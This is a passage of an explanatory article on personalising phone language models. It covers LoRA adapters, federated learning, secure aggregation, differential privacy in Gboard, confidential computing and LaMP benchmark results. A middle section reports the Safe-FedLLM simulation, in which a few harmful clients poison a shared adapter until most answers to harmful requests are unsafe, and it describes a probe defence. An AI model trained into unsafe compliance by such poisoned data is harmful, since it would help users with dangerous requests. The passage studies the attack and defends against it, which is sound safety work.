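If a server trains the adapter instead, the phone has to upload the text each night. Twenty thousand tokens of English take up about 80 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. But the text contains the customers' names, addresses and problems, and the customers never agreed to send them to an AI company. Sending activations or weight updates instead of text would protect those details only partly.

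The server keeps one copy of the base model in GPU memory for all users and stores each user's adapter separately. When requests from several users arrive together, it multiplies all of them by the shared weights W in one batch, then adds each user's correction, B(Ax). S-LoRA, a system published in 2023, serves thousands of adapters from a single machine this way, keeping most of them in main memory and moving them to the GPU when needed. The server can also train adapters this way, passing examples from many users through the frozen model together while each example updates only its owner's adapter.

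This saves a great deal of storage. The rank-16 adapter described earlier takes up 35 MB, and its base model takes up about 3.4 GB at 16 bits. For a million users, separate models would take up 3,400 terabytes, while adapters would take up 35 terabytes.

The computing is cheap too. With a frozen base model, each training token takes about four arithmetic operations per weight, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For the plumber's 60,000 tokens and a model with 3 billion weights, that comes to 720 trillion operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 300 trillion a second would finish in 2.4 seconds. If the GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, her update costs a fifth of a cent. Storage, networking and idle machines would add to this.

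At a fifth of a cent per user, cloud training would cost a company with 300 million users $600,000 a night. On the phone, the same update uses about a hundredth of a cent of electricity, which the user pays for. It also warms the phone and causes some battery wear. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to prefer on-device training, but these prices wouldn't stop a company that wanted to train in the cloud.

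### What confidential computing protects

Encryption can protect the plumber's records on their way to the server and on its disks, but ordinary training software has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor isolates the training program's memory and keeps it encrypted, so that even the server's operating system can't read it.

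The phone must also verify that it is connected to such a program, through a process called attestation. When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one for the training software. If they match, it encrypts the records so that only that program can open them. Changing a single line of the program would change the fingerprint, and the phone would not send anything.

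Apple already runs its larger models on a system with similar aims, Private Cloud Compute. Apple says the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. It has extended the system to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple describes it as a system for running models. A training service with the same no-storage rule would have to return each adapter to the phone and delete its own copy. The phone would upload the adapter again the next night, along with the new records.

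Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether it leaks data or trains badly. The hardware protections can also be broken. The TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the memory of servers with Intel and AMD protections and extract attestation keys. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack needs physical access to the server, so users still have to trust whoever runs the data center. The operator can usually also see when a phone connects and how much data it sends. The finished adapter may reveal some of its training data to anyone who obtains it.

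None of this makes the adapter itself safer. If training on the plumber's messages would give the model a bad habit, it will do so even on a perfectly protected server.

### Who can inspect the update

An ordinary cloud service has one safety advantage. Because its operator holds all the adapters, it can notice if a fault appears in thousands of them after a change to the training recipe, and withdraw them all before morning. It could also look at the training examples to find the cause. But this access also exposes everyone's records to a careless employee, a hacker or a court order.

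When phones do the training, the vendor can't tell how many customers have the same fault unless their phones report test results. Confidential computing falls between training on the phone and ordinary cloud training. The operator can't open an individual adapter, but outsiders can examine the published training code, and the protected program could test each adapter before releasing it.

For a daily update to a model of about 3 billion weights, training on the phone is better for privacy and fast enough. The cloud makes more sense for older phones and for models too large to train in a phone's memory. A vendor might also choose the cloud to test the adapters, but it should then tell users that this is why it wants their data.

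## How do many users' devices train one shared model?

Phones can train one shared model through federated learning, in which each phone uploads weight updates while its owner's messages stay on the phone. In each training round, a server averages the updates from thousands of phones.

The best-documented example is Google's Gboard keyboard. Its federated models with published sizes have 10 million weights or fewer, compared with 3 billion for the smaller of Apple's on-device models. Phones help train Gboard's models while they charge, often at night, but it takes weeks to produce a finished model.

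### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, which many later systems build on. Each round, the server picks a random group of available phones and sends them the current model. For Gboard, a phone is available only when it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi (McMahan and Ramage, 2017, *Federated Learning*). Each chosen phone trains the model on its own examples and uploads an update, which is the new weights minus the old ones. The server averages the updates, counting phones with more examples more heavily, and adds the average to the shared model.

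Take a single weight and three phones. Training raises the weight by 0.10 on a phone with 100 examples, lowers it by 0.02 on a phone with 300 and raises it by 0.05 on a phone with 600. The shared weight changes by:

(100 × 0.10 + 300 × (−0.02) + 600 × 0.05) / 1,000 = (10 − 6 + 30) / 1,000 = +0.034

A weight of 0.500 would become 0.534, and the server does the same calculation for every other weight in the model. A plain average would have raised the 0.500 to 0.543, because it would have counted the phone with 100 examples as much as the one with 600.

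A phone usually takes longer to send an update than to compute it. McMahan and his co-authors, who assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, had each phone train for longer between uploads instead of uploading after every training step. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

Whether averaging two neural networks produces a useful model can depend on their starting weights. The same researchers trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full set of images than either network alone. Two networks can do the same job with their parts arranged differently, so a given weight may not play the same role in both. Federated averaging avoids this problem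 by sending every participating device the same model at the start of each round.

LoRA adapters are harder to average because an adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, B and A. For example, if each matrix were a single number, and one phone had B = 1 and A = 1 while another had B = 3 and A = 3, the products would be 1 and 9, which average 5. A server that averaged the Bs and the As separately would get 2 × 2 = 4. It can average the products instead, but the result may need a higher rank than any one phone's adapter. Another option is to freeze A at the same values on every phone and average only B.

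### When users' data pull the model apart

The plumber writes about boilers and a teenager writes mostly in slang, so training on their phones moves the weights in different directions. The longer each phone trains before uploading, the further apart their copies of the model get.

This can make the average worse than it needs to be. Suppose the plumber's loss for some weight w is (w − 1)² and the teenager's is 9(w + 1)². Her best value is +1 and his is −1, but the same distance from the best value adds nine times as much to his loss. If both phones train until they reach their own best values, the average is 0 and the two losses add up to 10. The best shared value is −0.8, where they add up to 3.6. Repeated rounds with one small step per phone would reach that value, but they would require many more uploads.

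Which phones take part can also skew the result. McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times. A model trained during the American night would learn mostly from Americans' data.

Even the best compromise may suit some people badly, and −0.8 is far from the plumber's +1. Personalised federated learning addresses this by giving each user a private part of the model as well as a shared one. *FedP2EFT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two such designs. FedDPA-T gives each client (a participating device or organisation) one adapter that it shares for averaging and another that it keeps private. DEPT shares all of the model except the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, which stay private. This helps when users write in different languages.

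In FedP2EFT, devices keep their adapters private but jointly train a small network that determines which layers each adapter changes and at what rank. Each device runs its own text through the base model and records the mean and spread of the numbers entering each layer. The small network uses these statistics to score every possible rank in every layer. The device keeps the highest-scoring ranks that fit its memory budget and trains its adapter. To improve the small network, each device refines the scores on its own data, trains its copy of the network to predict the refined scores, and uploads only that copy for averaging.

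Tests included models with 1.4 and 3 billion weights and a dataset from 38 people writing in various languages. Eight of these people took no part in training the shared network. Adapters designed this way mostly outperformed those from competing methods.

### What an update can reveal

A server can learn some of what a user typed even if the messages never leave the phone. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a very simple model that treats a text as an unordered collection of words. Training changes only the weights for words that appear in the text, so the changed weights show which words the user typed. From the plumber's update, a server could learn that she had written "eviction" or a customer's surname, but not the order of her words.

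Deeper networks mix the words together, and an update based on many examples is harder to decode, but an attacker can sometimes still recover the text. An attacker who knows the starting model can guess a text, calculate the update it would have caused, and adjust the guess until the calculated update matches the real one. An update never contains more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but even a small amount may be embarrassing if it leaks.

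Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single update. One common way to do this uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three phones have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

- Phone 1 uploads 4 + 61 + 20 = 85.
- Phone 2 uploads 7 − 61 + 88 = 34.
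- Phone 3 uploads 2 − 20 − 88 = −106, which wraps round to 94.

The server adds 85, 34 and 94 to get 213, which wraps round to 13, the true total of 4, 7 and 2. Each upload on its own looks random. A real system does this for every weight and must also handle phones that disconnect halfway through. According to McMahan and Ramage, the server in Google's version can decrypt the average only if hundreds or thousands of users have taken part.

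Secure aggregation slows training. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training was notably slower for two Gboard models that used it. Secure aggregation also protects only the individual uploads. If one user has typed an unusual phrase many times, that still influences the total, and the finished model could suggest the phrase to strangers.

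### How differential privacy limits what the model remembers

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model, so the model would probably have come out much the same without that data. Gboard's training does this in two steps, clipping and adding noise.

Clipping limits the size of each update. The phone calculates the update's length by squaring the change in every weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For the British English model, Xu and colleagues set the limit at 5. If the plumber's update had a length of 20, her phone would divide every change by four. An update shorter than 5 would stay the same. The server then divides the total of the updates by the number of phones, so in this version people who type more don't count for more.

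The server also adds random noise to the total. Gboard's noise had a standard deviation of 35, seven times the clipping limit of 5. No phone can move the total for any weight by more than that limit, so the noise hides any one person's contribution, while a change shared by thousands of phones adds up to enough to be detected.

Adding noise to protect privacy without losing accuracy is much easier for a company with a huge number of users. Xu's team got similar accuracy when they increased both the number of phones per round and the noise multiplier about thirteenfold, from 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 to 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Repeated contributions from the same phone weaken the protection, so Gboard also makes each phone wait, often for several days, before it can take part again.

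The usual measure of the protection is ε (epsilon). Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, give the formal definition. For any set of possible outcomes of training:

P(outcome with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without her data) + δ

"Her data" means everything on one device. The limit must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. The second number, δ, allows a tiny chance that the limit fails, and Google sets δ at one in ten billion.

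Suppose a customer has texted the plumber a six-digit alarm code, and that training without her data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a keyboard that suggests that code after "the alarm is". Including her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, or about 22,000 in a million (2.2%) if ε is 10.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes ε = 1 as a strong guarantee and ε = 10 as a reasonable one. "Reasonable" seems generous for ε = 10, since e^10 is about 22,000. But ε describes the worst case, and attempts to extract data from such models suggest that real leakage may be well below that limit.

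Differential privacy doesn't hide what many people have in common. If half a school types the same rumour, the model may learn it. Differential privacy also wouldn't work for a per-user adapter, which is meant to depend heavily on one person's data.

### Gboard from 2017 to 2026

Google announced its first test of federated learning in April 2017. When Gboard suggested a search, the phone recorded the context and whether the user tapped the suggestion, and federated learning used these records to improve later suggestions. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reported that Gboard had more than a billion installs. By 2022, Google was also using federated learning for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, "Hey Google" detection and suggested replies in its Messages app (McMahan and Thakurta, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, 2022). Apple built its own system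 for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard.

The early models had no formal privacy guarantee. In 2020, Google added clipping and noise when it trained the Spanish model for Spain, and in 2022 a Spanish model became the first production model with a published guarantee, at ε = 8.9. By February 2024 there were more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The models for Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish had the lowest ε, 0.994. To reach it in Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, which took 14 days.

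In live tests by Xu and colleagues, German users accepted the new model's next-word suggestions 8.3% more often than the old model's, and British users 3.3% more often. The old models in both countries counted which words tend to follow which. In the United States, the old model was already a neural network, trained without differential privacy. Users there accepted the private model's suggestions 0.4% less often, though the suggestions matched the typed word 0.1% more often. So most of the gain in Germany and Britain probably came from switching to a neural network trained on real typing, and differential privacy did little harm to the suggestions.

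A second type of model reranks candidate words as people type. In seven language versions, it raised typing speed by 0.3 to 0.8% and reduced the share of words that users changed by 0.7 to 2.0%. These gains are too small to notice in one message, but they add up over a billion keyboards.

Since then, large models have helped to train the small ones. Google's engineers can't read what people type on Gboard, so Wu and colleagues used a large language model to produce text that resembles it. The model selected web pages on subjects people might discuss on their phones, turned some of them into chats and wrote other chats from scratch. A small model trained on this text and no user data predicted 14.5% of American users' next words correctly, compared with 11.8% for the same model trained on ordinary web text. In India, the figures were 5.3% and 4.4%.

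Most of that advantage disappeared once both models had also trained on users' phones. In the final live test, Americans typed 0.11% faster with the new model and changed 0.64% fewer words, and the differences in India were 0.04% and 0.05%. The bigger benefit was faster training. The new American model reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds, compared with 1,100 for the old recipe. Fewer rounds also expose users' data less.

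*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. It attributes improvements of 3 to 13% in key measures to adapting small models to mobile typing. Typing on millions of phones can also influence a proofreading model too large to train on any of them. Google has started using small federated models to score synthetic sentences by how closely they resemble real typing, and the larger model trains mostly on the best matches.

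### The newest version trains on servers

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest deployment, in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of training on them. Training runs on servers with the kind of protected hardware described in the previous section. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) had already reported using secure hardware to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries.

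Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the exact program that will process the data is listed in a public log. A separate protected service holds the decryption keys and releases them only to that program. Google's engineers receive the trained model but can't open the examples, and outsiders can read the program to check that it adds enough noise. In the old system, nobody outside Google could verify what the server did.

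This is hardly federated learning under the definition at the start of this section, because the user's text leaves the phone. In 2024 Google proposed a broader definition, based on users' control over their data and over what programs may do with it. Users now have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations.

In exchange, training is faster and reaches more people. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system over 38 days, but it used data from only 8.5 million. Most of the others never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

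The new system can also spread each person's contributions more evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone in the old system could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between turns. The new system needed only three turns per phone, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This reduced the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee by almost half.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new English model as with the old one and made about as many changes to its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Google reports a privacy budget one-third the size, 0.215 instead of 0.641, but these figures use another measure, ρ (rho). A simple conversion is:

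ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, this gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than "three times" suggests.

It isn't clear how well any of this would work for a phone assistant. The upload is probably small enough, since the rank-16 adapter described earlier has 17.4 million weights, not many more than the largest of these typing models. But older phones can't run the training, so the shared adapter would learn mainly from people with expensive phones. Training on protected servers would avoid that, but Google has so far used 14 machines to train models of up to 10 million weights, and Daly's team expects that much larger models may need GPUs.

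### What a few harmful contributors can do

A shared model learns from everyone who takes part, including people who want to damage it. In a keyboard, the worst result might be an offensive suggestion, but an assistant could learn to help with dangerous requests, which is much more serious. Averaging would pass the fault on to every user.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulation with ten clients. Each client had 500 training examples, which were real chatbot conversations for ordinary clients and examples of unsafe answers for harmful ones. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen clients trained a shared adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Afterwards, the researchers gave the shared model a standard set of harmful requests, and another language model judged whether its answers were safe. The table shows results for one of four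 combinations of datasets.

| Harmful clients out of ten | Answers judged safe | Answers judged safe, with *Safe-FedLLM*'s best defence | Helpfulness out of 10, without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | not applicable | 2.7 |
| 2 | 20.8% | 77.3% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 77.1% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 75.0% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 7.7% | 75.4% | 3.3 |

Two harmful clients were enough to cause most of the damage. Helpfulness rose slightly, so a vendor that checked only helpfulness would have released the model. With a different set of ordinary conversations, only 53.9% of answers were safe even when no client was harmful. Harmless data can also weaken safety, for reasons a later section covers.

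Two clients out of ten is a large share, equivalent to 1,300 phones in a Gboard round of 6,500. Clipping also limits an attacker's influence, because no phone can contribute more than the limit, however extreme its update. A lone attacker therefore has little influence on a large federation, but a coordinated group could have more, as could a lone attacker in a small federation of companies or hospitals.

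### Detecting harmful updates

Many older defences discard updates that differ from the rest or give them less weight. With three harmful clients, the best of seven such methods raised the share of safe answers from 14.8% to only 20.6%. Tao and colleagues argue that these methods depend on assumptions that don't hold for adapters, for instance that updates from honest clients all look alike.

*Safe-FedLLM* instead uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize harmful updates. Before federated training begins, the developer simulates ordinary and harmful clients and records how training changes their adapters. The probe uses only the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to a standard length so that only their direction matters. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the update is harmful.

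The server uses these probabilities to give each client a trust score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's share of the average by it. In the earlier example with three phones, suppose the phone with 600 examples gets a score of 0.05 and the others get 1. It now counts as if it had 30 examples:

(100 × 0.10 + 300 × (−0.02) + 30 × 0.05) / 430 ≈ +0.013

The shared weight rises by 0.013 instead of 0.034. If the average trust score in a round is very low, the server skips the round and keeps the previous model.

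The probe gets less reliable as training goes on. The updates change as the shared model changes, and a growing proportion of the probe's flags are false alarms. Two versions of the defence therefore stop revising the trust scores after the first 20 rounds. The third, which did best overall and supplies the figures in the table, has each client train a second "shadow" adapter only for the probe to examine. Because this adapter is separate from the shared model, its updates stay comparable from round to round.

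These are impressive results for such a simple classifier, but they come from a simulation in which the developer knew what to look for. The probe seems to have been trained on the same datasets that supplied the harmful clients, though on different examples, so it might miss other kinds of harm. It works poorly on other base models, so a vendor would have to train a new probe whenever it changed its base model. All clients must start with identical adapter weights. The shadow adapter also doubled the memory needed for training, from about 21 to 41 GB in the experiment, and phones have little to spare. The method helps only if each contributor's device runs the shadow training without tampering.

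A bigger problem is that the probe works only if the server can see each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the total of all the updates. Without secure aggregation, the server can screen contributors, but it can also try to reconstruct their data.

The vendor can avoid this choice by testing the averaged model before release and, if it fails, training it further on safe answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that this training can restore much of the lost safety without anyone inspecting individual updates. However, the harmful clients will still be there in the next round, and a test can miss faults that its designers didn't think of.

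Protected hardware might make it possible to screen users' examples while keeping them private. In Google's new system, the server program can already read each person's examples without revealing them to Google's staff. In principle, it could also reject harmful examples before training and report only a noisy count of the rejections. Google could even keep the filter's details secret, since Daly and colleagues' design lets a developer hide how the program processes each user's data while the part that protects privacy stays public. So far, Google has used the system mainly for training. If it added such a filter, its engineers would have trouble telling when the filter was wrong, because they couldn't read the rejected messages.

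## How much does training on one person's data improve a model?

Training on one person's data usually improves a model only a little once the model has learned the task from other people's data. Geyko and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion weights on seven tasks, and training on other users' records improved its results on all seven. Also adding an adapter trained on one person's own records made a big difference on only one task, predicting the tags people give to films.

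### What the scores mean

Most of the evidence comes from a benchmark that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues introduced in *LaMP* (2023). Each test item contains a request, one person's earlier records and the answer that person gave. In one item, the model has to predict a star rating from a review that begins "This book was fantastic!! Such a touching story of growing up". The prompt can include a few of the reviewer's earlier reviews and ratings. The prediction is correct if it matches the reviewer's own rating.

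In the film-tagging task, the model reads a film's description and chooses one of 15 tags, such as "dark comedy", "dystopia" or "twist ending". People use these tags in different ways, so a person's earlier choices help predict which tag they would choose. In other tasks, the model guesses which of two papers a researcher cited, sorts news articles into categories, or writes headlines, paper titles or tweets as a particular person would.

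For the writing tasks, the usual score is a crude one that counts how many words the model's text shares with the person's own. Suppose the plumber wrote "Tuesday at nine works". A model that writes "Nine on Tuesday is fine" scores 0.44 out of 1 even though the meaning is the same, while one that writes "Tuesday at ten works" scores 0.75 even though the time is wrong by an hour.

LaMP's scoring is automatic, and Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures take no account of the user. A higher score doesn't mean that the user would prefer the answer. They also point out that LaMP's texts are short and mostly public, so a model's original training may have included some of them. Predicting a rating is slightly artificial, since online reviews usually come with one. Every item is a single request, so LaMP doesn't test how a personal model behaves in a long conversation.

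Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The organisers don't publish the official test answers, so *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on the validation set. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a model with 9 billion weights and retrieves up to 20 records per request, whereas Geyko and colleagues retrieved at most four for a much smaller model. The safest comparisons are between methods within one study.

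### Most of the gain comes from other people's data

For each task, Geyko and colleagues trained one task adapter on many people's records, then tested it on other people. They ran each test with and without retrieval, which placed the person's four most relevant records in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for the first four tasks and word overlap for the other three, and higher is better for both.

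| Task | Base model | Base model with retrieval | Task adapter | Task adapter with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | 0.500 | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.716 |
| Tagging films | 0.136 | 0.278 | 0.468 | 0.547 |
| Categorising news | 0.256 | 0.542 | 0.646 | 0.741 |
| Predicting star ratings | 0.437 | 0.648 | 0.712 | 0.784 |
| Writing headlines | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.211 |
| Writing paper titles | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
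| Paraphrasing tweets | 0.395 | 0.414 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

On six of the seven tasks, an adapter trained without the person's data did better than the base model given four of the person's records. The base model was bad at these tasks. It chose the right film tag 13.6% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing, and its citation choices were no better than a coin toss. Some of the adapter's gain on writing tasks may come from learning house style, because all the headlines are from the Huffington Post.

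The exception is citations, where almost the only clue is what the researcher has written before. The task adapter alone reached 53.6%, and adding retrieval raised this to 71.6%. The model apparently had to learn from other people's data how to use a list of someone's papers before the list helped much.

### What a person's own records add

Geyko and colleagues next trained a per-user adapter on top of the task adapter. They used the method introduced in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) and the same test users, who were the people with the longest histories for each task. They trained each adapter on the user's older records and tested it on the latest ones. These scores don't match the table above because the task adapters were different and the prompt included one retrieved record both before and after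 the personal training.

| Task | Test questions per user | Task adapter | With per-user adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 33 | 0.361 | 0.488 |
| Categorising news | 123 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| Writing headlines | 67 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Choosing a citation | 1.2 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Predicting star ratings (average error, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 1.1 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
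| Writing paper titles | 1.1 | 0.494 | 0.486 |

Accuracy on film tags rose by 12.7 percentage points, and nothing else changed much. The last four rows are close to meaningless, because each person answered only about one question. The improvement in star ratings, for example, was about two stars in total across roughly 110 reviews. But the news and headline tasks had thousands of test questions each, and personal training clearly added very little to accuracy on them.

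The film-tagging improvement held when Geyko and colleagues trained and tested all 100 adapters on an iPhone, where accuracy rose from 36.6% to 48.6%. Training took a median of three minutes per person.

### Why 12.7 points can also be 3.0

The gain of 12.7 points is an average over all test questions. The average gain per person is much lower, at 3.0 points, because a few people supplied a large share of the questions and also gained the most.

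Half of the 100 film taggers had 36 or fewer records to train on. The eight with 100 or more gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. If the other 92 people gained about 1.8 points each, the average per person is:

(8 × 17 + 92 × 1.8) / 100 ≈ 3.0

Now suppose the eight heavy users supplied 70% of the questions. The average per question is then:

0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 1.8 ≈ 12.4

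That is close to the reported 12.7. A company could truthfully advertise the larger number, but the smaller one better reflects what an ordinary user would notice.

Some of the gain could have come from extra practice at tagging films, using anyone's tags. To check, Geyko and colleagues trained each person's adapter on someone else's history. Accuracy over all questions rose by 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 when the adapter was trained on the person's own history, so about nine-tenths of the gain was personal. With each person counted equally, accuracy rose by 1.0 point with someone else's history and 3.0 with their own, so about a third of the average person's small gain didn't depend on their own data.

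A long history isn't enough to make personal training work. The headline writers averaged 270 earlier records, about five times as many as the film taggers, but their word-overlap score rose by only 0.001. The news task averaged 220 records and gained 0.6 points. A news article's topic depends mostly on the article, whereas a film tag depends a lot on who chooses it. Personal training probably needs both a long history and a habit that differs from other people's, but this reading is tentative because the largest gain came from only eight heavy users.

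### Why two earlier studies seemed to disagree

Per-user adapters looked much better than this in a study by Tan and colleagues, who used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, and reported improvements on all seven tasks. Some of these improvements were tiny in absolute terms. The average error on star ratings fell by a fifth, from 0.223 to 0.179, but this amounts to about five fewer stars of error in total across 112 test reviews. On citations, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.3%, which is three more correct answers out of 123.

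The film-tagging gain was larger, but retrieval could produce most of it:

| Tan and colleagues' film-tagging test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task training only | 47.8% |
| With a per-user adapter | 60.0% |
| With four retrieved records | 62.2% |
| With both | 64.5% |

The adapter added 12.2 points without retrieval and 2.3 points when the model could already see four records. For the iPhone results, Geyko and colleagues measured the per-user gain with only one retrieved record, so it might well have been smaller with four.

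Later in 2024, Salemi and Zamani reported a much less favourable result in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They trained 37,560 personal adapters for a model with 11 billion weights, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. The average relative improvement over the unpersonalised model was 1.07% with the adapters, 14.92% with retrieval, and 15.98% with both. On film tags, where Tan and colleagues had seen their big gain, the adapters raised accuracy from 35.9% to 36.0%.

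The most likely explanation is that Salemi and Zamani skipped the task adapter, so each personal adapter had to learn both the task and the person from that person's records alone. Those records sometimes didn't match the task. For citations, the adapter was trained to write abstracts from titles, then tested on predicting which of two papers the person would cite. The histories were also mostly shorter, averaging 185 records for star ratings, compared with 960 in Tan and colleagues' test.

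Salemi and Zamani also found that adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories on five of the seven tasks, while retrieval became less likely to help as histories grew. They suggest that the right records are harder to find in a longer history. The pattern did not hold for writing paper titles. In 17 of the 18 cases where training made the titles worse, the person was not the main author of most of the papers in their history, so the adapter had learned their co-authors' style. An adapter trained on a phone could likewise learn the wrong style from forwarded emails, shared documents or messages that an AI drafted.

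The adapters helped most with email subject lines, which come from a private collection that the base model had probably never trained on. This is encouraging for phones, where most data is private. But retrieval helped far more on the same task, raising word overlap from 0.335 to 0.433, while the best adapter raised it only to 0.343.

### Smaller adapters and better starting points

More recent work has tried to make personal training cheaper or get more out of a short history. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, leave the model's weights alone and adjust the activations that pass between its layers. If x is the list of numbers at one layer, their method replaces it with:

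x′ = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

R reduces the long list to a few coordinates, and Wx + b computes new values for them. The bracket is the difference between the new and old values, and Rᵀ converts it back into a full-length list. The model's activations therefore change only along a few directions. Training fits R, W and b once for all users, then fits a second, smaller set of parameters for each person.

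On film tags this reached 63.0%, compared with 60.0% for Tan and colleagues' adapters and 46.6% with the shared adjustment alone. It did slightly worse than their adapters on tweets. For film tags, the personal part is roughly 70,000 numbers, equivalent to about 0.001% of the model's weights, so a phone could easily store it or back it up. Liu and colleagues arrived at the design by comparing activations with and without personal records in the prompt. The records shifted the activations in a similar direction for everyone, with some differences between individuals. This fits the finding that much of the improvement can come from other people's data.

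*Never Start from Scratch* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes XPerT, a system that starts training from a model somebody else has already personalised. A server stores many such models, and another language model describes how each one's style differs from the base model's. The phone compares these descriptions with its owner's writing, downloads the model that matches best and trains it further. With a good match, training took 83% less time, and the system used personal data up to 51% more efficiently.

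These savings mean that a model reaches a similar result sooner, not that it reaches a better one. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues used 16 styles imitated by ChatGPT, such as a friendly expert or a sarcastic one, and real people's styles are probably harder to match. The system also requires users to upload their personal models. Wang and colleagues consider the privacy risk minimal because it is hard to recover exact training data from a model, but keeping the adapter on the phone would protect privacy better.

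They looked for a shortcut because they estimate that fine-tuning usually needs at least thousands of examples, while a smartphone user sends and receives only 50 to 100 texts a day. If half of those are the user's own, collecting a thousand takes three to six weeks. Another way to make up for the shortage is to generate synthetic examples with a cloud model, as Zhong and colleagues' system does.

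Newer tests have begun to move beyond short answers, but so far they provide more evidence about prompts than about training. In *LaMP-QA*, Salemi and Zamani (2025) tested long answers to questions and found that adding personal context improved performance by up to 39%.

### Which information belongs in the weights?

The best argument for personal training is that some habits show up only across many records. The longest history among the film taggers has 774 records. An adapter can learn from all of them, while a prompt with four retrieved records includes only about half a percent. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, prompts without retrieved records were also two to five times shorter.

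Training can also help when a request is unlike anything in the person's past. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 records least similar to each request. When the model generated paper titles, retrieving one of these records gave a word-overlap score of 0.475, no better than the 0.476 it scored without personal data. Training a per-user adapter on the same records raised the score to 0.493.

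The evidence that training improves a model's grasp of a person's writing style is weak, even though style seems well suited to training because it is spread thinly over everything a person writes. Per-user adapters barely changed the scores for headlines, titles and tweets on the iPhone study's model. Those scores measure word overlap, which might miss an improvement in tone, so they don't rule out a benefit. Some style preferences also fit in a sentence. The plumber can write "reply in two lines and include the call-out fee" in a standing instruction, with no training.

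Facts that change should be stored outside the weights. If the plumber raises her fee from £60 to £75, an adapter trained on hundreds of replies containing "£60" may keep generating the old price for some time. Retrieval can also return old messages containing the old price, but she can correct it by editing one entry in a list of current prices. The same applies to addresses, the names of customers' dogs and appointments.

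Retrieval is also better for anything a person may want to inspect or delete. The plumber can read her stored records and find the one that caused a strange reply, but she can't read an adapter. To remove one customer's messages from an adapter with certainty, the phone would have to restore a version from before the messages arrived and retrain it without them. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found that adapters pose a lower risk of leaking their training data than standard fine-tuning, but that some design choices unexpectedly increase memorisation. Putting personal records in a prompt also has risks, including that the model may flatter the user, which a later section covers.

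A sensible phone assistant would therefore use both, keeping facts and sensitive records in a store the user can edit, putting simple preferences in a written instruction, and training an adapter on repeated choices that are hard to put into words. For the plumber, these choices might include which jobs she marks as urgent or which customers she offers a discount. Film tagging is more like that kind of judgement than like writing a message.

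### Is every night better than once a month?

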